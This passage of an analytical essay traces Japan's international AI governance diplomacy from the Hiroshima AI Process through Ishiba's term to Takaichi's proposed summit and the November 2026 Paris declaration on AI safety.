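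Ishiba told the Diet in January 2025 that his was the first minority ruling party in about three decades. Iwaya acknowledged in his interview with Hosoya that people might worry about the "stability and continuity" of Japan's diplomacy. A prime minister who has to bargain for every bill has less time for conferences, and the Diet was in session when the Friends Group met. But the group needed no new law, and by September Ishiba had met leaders from 90 countries. If he was short of time, I would expect him to have cut back on such meetings before cutting a line from a speech.

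**US tariffs.** Iwaya called the tariff talks with Washington "nothing but tough", and they took up much of the government's attention in mid-2025. Ishiba brought up tariffs with Trump at Kananaskis. But the talks are only a partial explanation, because they began in April, after the Paris summit and the Tokyo meeting, and ended in a deal at the end of July, well before the General Assembly.

The speeches are the best evidence of Ishiba's other priorities. At the UN, in the 80th year after the war, he talked about the Security Council, Gaza and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Jiji Press' *Ishiba Leaves to Attend U.N. Session, Meet with Trump* (2025) noted that he was already due to leave office, so this was one of his last chances to tell the world what mattered to him. Kishida skipped the same debate a year earlier, shortly before stepping down, so there is no farewell UN speech to compare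 with Ishiba's.

By July 2025 the process had become routine policy. A list of government AI measures published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025) included its outcomes as one item, along with the appointment of a chief AI officer in each ministry. Ikuina, Mikanagi and Akahori could present Japan's position without a new decision from the prime minister, and Onishi did the same under Takaichi. As the founder of the process, Kishida had more reason than his successors to attend in person, whatever they thought of it.

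The last two explanations, that Ishiba cared more about other things and that the process could run without him, fit the record best and are compatible. His absence from the Tokyo meeting is weak evidence that he was indifferent to AI, because Takaichi put AI at the centre of her growth strategy and still sent a message instead of attending. His silence on AI at the UN is stronger evidence that AI diplomacy ranked low among his personal priorities, because he could choose his own themes there and a major AI launch was two days away.

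## Continuity of aims: rules, adoption and help for developing countries

Ishiba rarely talked about AI abroad, so his speeches are a poorer guide to Japan's aims than his government's decisions about what to sign, what to ask of other countries and what to offer them.

In Paris, Kishida had aimed for wide use of the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, benefits for people everywhere, and technical remedies for disinformation. Under Ishiba, Japan mostly promoted the existing texts instead of proposing new ones, and it did more for developing countries. It almost stopped mentioning the remedies for disinformation in its statements abroad.

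### Two signatures in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. According to the communications ministry's December 2025 briefing, Japanese officials had the impression that the focus had moved from "safety" to "opportunity", meaning innovation, research and investment.

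Japan was among the 62 countries and regions that backed the AI Action Summit's closing statement, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to support. The statement commits its supporters to very little. It sets broad priorities, such as wider access to AI, trustworthy systems and less concentrated markets, but no deadlines. Its most definite promise was to start the UN's Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and UN members had already agreed to both in 2024. Nine countries also founded a platform for public-interest AI, but Japan was not one of them. The statement mentions the Hiroshima AI Process once, in a list of existing efforts that also includes the work of UNESCO and the African Union.

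Japan therefore gave up little by backing the statement, though it sided with France, India and China on a text its main ally had refused. This is modest evidence that Japan still preferred a vague common text to none.

On 11 February, during the same summit, Japan signed a treaty that could matter more, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Japan, an observer, took part in the negotiations. Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to use. They must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment.

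Unlike the Code of Conduct, the treaty can bind governments. But it will bind Japan only if Japan ratifies it as well as signing it, and it takes effect only after five countries have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. In December 2025 the communications ministry listed 16 countries, including Japan, and the EU as signatories.

Unlike the summit statement, the treaty did not divide Japan from its allies. Britain and the United States, then under Joe Biden, signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Kishida was still prime minister then, but Japan signed only under Ishiba, whose government thus took a step towards binding rules that Kishida's had not. The difference is minor, because Kishida's officials had helped to negotiate the text and countries were signing as they finished their preparations at home.

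### The G7 statement of June 2025

Japan still focused mainly on the Hiroshima AI Process. It asked Canada, as G7 president, to continue the process and concentrate on Japan's two priorities for the year: increasing use of the Reporting Framework and adding members to the Friends Group.

Japan made a similar case at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting on 4 June, less than two weeks before the G7 summit. Hideto Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister, promoted the framework and the group. He also asked for more outreach to Southeast Asia and for "interoperability", meaning national rules compatible enough that a company can follow several without starting afresh for each. Many countries expressed support, according to *Results of the Visit to the French Republic by Mr. KAWASAKI Hideto* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

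At Kananaskis, the leaders of the G7 (2025) gave Japan part of what it had asked for. Their statement, "AI for Prosperity", has four themes: AI in government, AI in small firms, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. The process comes up in three places:

- In the passage on small firms, the leaders promised tools to make businesses and consumers more confident about AI, drawing on the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process.
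- In an annex on AI adoption, they promised a toolkit for firms that deploy AI, joint work "aligned with" the process on the difficulties such firms face, and efforts to raise awareness of the Reporting Framework.
- In the passage on developing countries, they listed the Friends Group as one of six initiatives through which they would coordinate their help.

This can be read as a sign that the process survived. The leaders issued no general communiqué that year, only short statements on six subjects, which left less room than usual for older projects. They still mentioned the process, the Reporting Framework and the Friends Group, and credited the progress made under Japan's and Italy's presidencies. The United States and Britain joined this statement after staying out of the one in Paris. The promise to publicise the Reporting Framework matched the first of Japan's two priorities. A toolkit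 for small firms could be a sensible next step, because a code has to reach the companies that use AI at some point.

The argument that the process was demoted rests on the purpose the leaders gave it. The G7 had written the Code with the gravest dangers of the most advanced systems in mind. In 2025 the leaders cited the process mainly as a way for small firms to reassure their customers, and mentioned none of those dangers. Japan's usual phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", became "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and the word "safe" appeared only in the title of an earlier G7 plan on AI at work. The leaders also did not mention disinformation or the labelling of AI content.

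Kishida had launched the Friends Group to spread a set of rules, but the leaders listed it beside development programmes such as FAIR Forward and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. They did not invite more countries to join, although Japan's second priority had been to expand the group.

I think each reading is right about something different. The institutions survived, but the G7 gave lower priority to their original purpose. It is harder to say that this went against Japan's wishes, because Japan had asked for more reports and more members, neither of which meant stronger rules or more work on extreme risks. Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire later shifted towards companies that deploy AI, as the Kananaskis statement had.

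### A law as "a model for the world"

In December 2024 Ishiba told the government's AI Strategy Council that Japan's legal system for AI would be "a model for the world", according to Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*. His cabinet sent an AI bill to the Diet in February 2025, and the Diet passed it that May.

The law mainly promotes AI. It creates a headquarters of all the ministers, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan for AI. The government must also write guidelines that follow international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise companies. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the law contains no new penalties.

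In February 2024 a project team of Kishida's Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill stricter than the law of 2025. It would have made companies with advanced AI systems notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa argues that the team was less worried about risks in Japan than about foreign criticism if advanced AI caused trouble and Japan had no adequate law. If so, concern about foreign opinion may also help explain why the 2025 law was lighter. By then the United States had turned against regulation under Donald Trump, so a country that wanted to look up to date had less reason to be strict.

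Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, presented the law to the foreign press on 30 July 2025. His slides, *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025), described the approach as "promotion of innovation while mitigating risks". According to the slides, Japan would combine its existing laws with guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, and would lead international discussions on AI governance. One of the law's basic principles is that Japan should play a leading role in international cooperation.

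The presentation also promoted Japan. Its subtitle repeated Ishiba's aim of making Japan "the World's Most AI-Friendly Country", and much of the rest was about attracting foreign researchers, with mentions of hot springs and bullet trains. Kiuchi acknowledged that AI was developing and spreading more slowly in Japan than elsewhere. The law was primarily a response to that problem and only secondarily a contribution to world governance.

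The law is also hard to treat as a model for other countries. Voluntary guidance may work in Japan because most companies there accept and follow the government's norms, as Ichikawa points out. Adopting the law would not give companies elsewhere the same habit. Even in Japan, guidelines often fail to reach small companies, and criminals ignore them.

Ichikawa's account of Japan's wider strategy is more persuasive. Japan cannot set standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU does. It is better placed to get others to agree on a few shared principles, partly because it is the only Asian member of the G7. On this view, interoperability was a realistic aim for Japan, and Kawasaki's request at the OECD shows that it was still the aim under Ishiba.

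In July 2026, just over a year after the Diet passed the 2025 law, Takaichi announced a review of the law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She also promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute, which Kishida's government had set up in February 2024. The review suggests that the law had left the government without enough means to check the most powerful systems.

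### Training, Africa and the United Nations

Japan did more new work on helping developing countries. In August 2025 it hosted the ninth Tokyo International Conference on African Development (TICAD9) and pledged training and other support for 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. At the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September, Akahori cited the pledge as an example of Japan's help for the Global South. He added that Japan already trained foreign officials using the Hiroshima AI Process.

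The pledge filled an obvious gap, since the Friends Group had only three African members by the end of Ishiba's term. Training also gives a government a practical reason to work with Japan, unlike a voluntary statement of support. However, Akahori did not explain who counts as an AI professional or how much training each would get. A short online course and a year of study could both count, so the number alone is a poor measure of the effort.

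A smaller event in Tokyo combined this aim with Japan's interest in rules. On 28 and 29 May 2025, the GPAI centre that Kishida had promised in Paris held a workshop for more than 150 AI experts from about 40 countries. According to the communications ministry's briefing, the centre invited people from Southeast Asian and African countries that had not joined GPAI. Participants discussed how to make different governance frameworks compatible, how to build AI for more languages and cultures, and how poorer countries could use AI. A research project with Southeast Asian countries was due to follow. Ishiba's government used the centre for much the same purpose as Kishida had intended.

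At the UN, Japan spoke as a supporter of forums led by others. Akahori told the launch meeting that Japan would "actively participate" in the Global Dialogue and build on the Hiroshima AI Process under the idea of human security, which puts the safety and dignity of individuals first. The UN gives Japan a much larger audience than the Friends Group does, one that includes China and nearly all of Africa. But Japan does not choose the agenda there, and it has to compete with every other country promoting its own framework.

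In his second speech that day, to the Security Council, Akahori discussed military AI, which the Paris summit's statement had expressly left out. He said AI could make armed forces more efficient and help protect civilians, but could also lead to misuse and unintended escalation. He called for a shared understanding of what the technology can and cannot do, help for countries with less expertise, and "realistic and practical efforts" towards responsible use. He did not propose a ban or a treaty, extending Japan's preference for voluntary measures to a new field.

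He also overstated what the Reporting Framework does. He told the council that the framework's purpose was "to verify the implementation status" of companies that follow the Code, but the OECD does not verify the reports. Diplomats who had never seen the questionnaire could easily have concluded that Japan had helped to create an inspection system.

### The summit Japan wants to host

Takaichi wants Japan to take on a more ambitious role as a convenor by hosting its own AI summit. French President Emmanuel Macron gave the plan early support in a joint statement on AI with her on 1 April 2026, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two countries also agreed to hold high-level talks on AI, to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, and to help other countries build their AI industries and skills.

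In July, Japan used the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue in Geneva to seek more support. Onishi announced the summit and, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, discussed it with representatives of the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. In the main session, he argued that frontier AI (the most advanced models) was making security risks more complex and serious. He still presented the Hiroshima AI Process as Japan's main achievement, calling its texts the first international norms for advanced AI.

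Three days after the Geneva meeting, Takaichi told the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, to arrange the summit quickly with the countries concerned, according to the instruction published by the Prime Minister's Office. Four months later, Japan was still aiming to host it. The summit would give Japan a larger forum than the Friends Group, especially if China came, but so far the plan is better evidence of Japan's ambition than of its ability to bring countries together. The attendance of ministers at the Friends Group in Tokyo in March 2026 is stronger evidence of that ability.

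### Did Takaichi refuse to sign in November 2026?

On 9 November 2026, France hosted a meeting on AI safety and security. Takaichi joined online and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new dangers that countries had to face together, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. Two days later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she had not signed the final document. Not signing would have been a striking break with February 2025, when Japan signed a much vaguer text.

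Japan probably signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, despite a report that it did not. An early list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six countries and the Japanese company Sakana AI, but not Japan. It also notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was being updated. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, names nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

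The declaration's wording was also changing. The Canadian version calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification". Most likely, Japan joined slightly late and Ziegler relied on an early list, in which case Japan never refused to join. Japan's appearance on the Dutch list could be a clerical error, since Sakana AI disappeared from it at the same time. But the Dutch government signed the declaration itself, and its list is the later of the two.

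The declaration Japan signed is much closer to the concerns of 2023 than the Kananaskis statement was. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format, unless the findings are sensitive, and to give whistleblowers safe channels. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training. The declaration names the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts that helped prepare for it.

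CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Critics had made much the same complaint about the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and 2024. Neither the United States nor China is on the Dutch list, although American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are. Japan supported the declaration, but France had called the meeting, and Takaichi used her speech there to promote the summit that Japan still hoped to hold.
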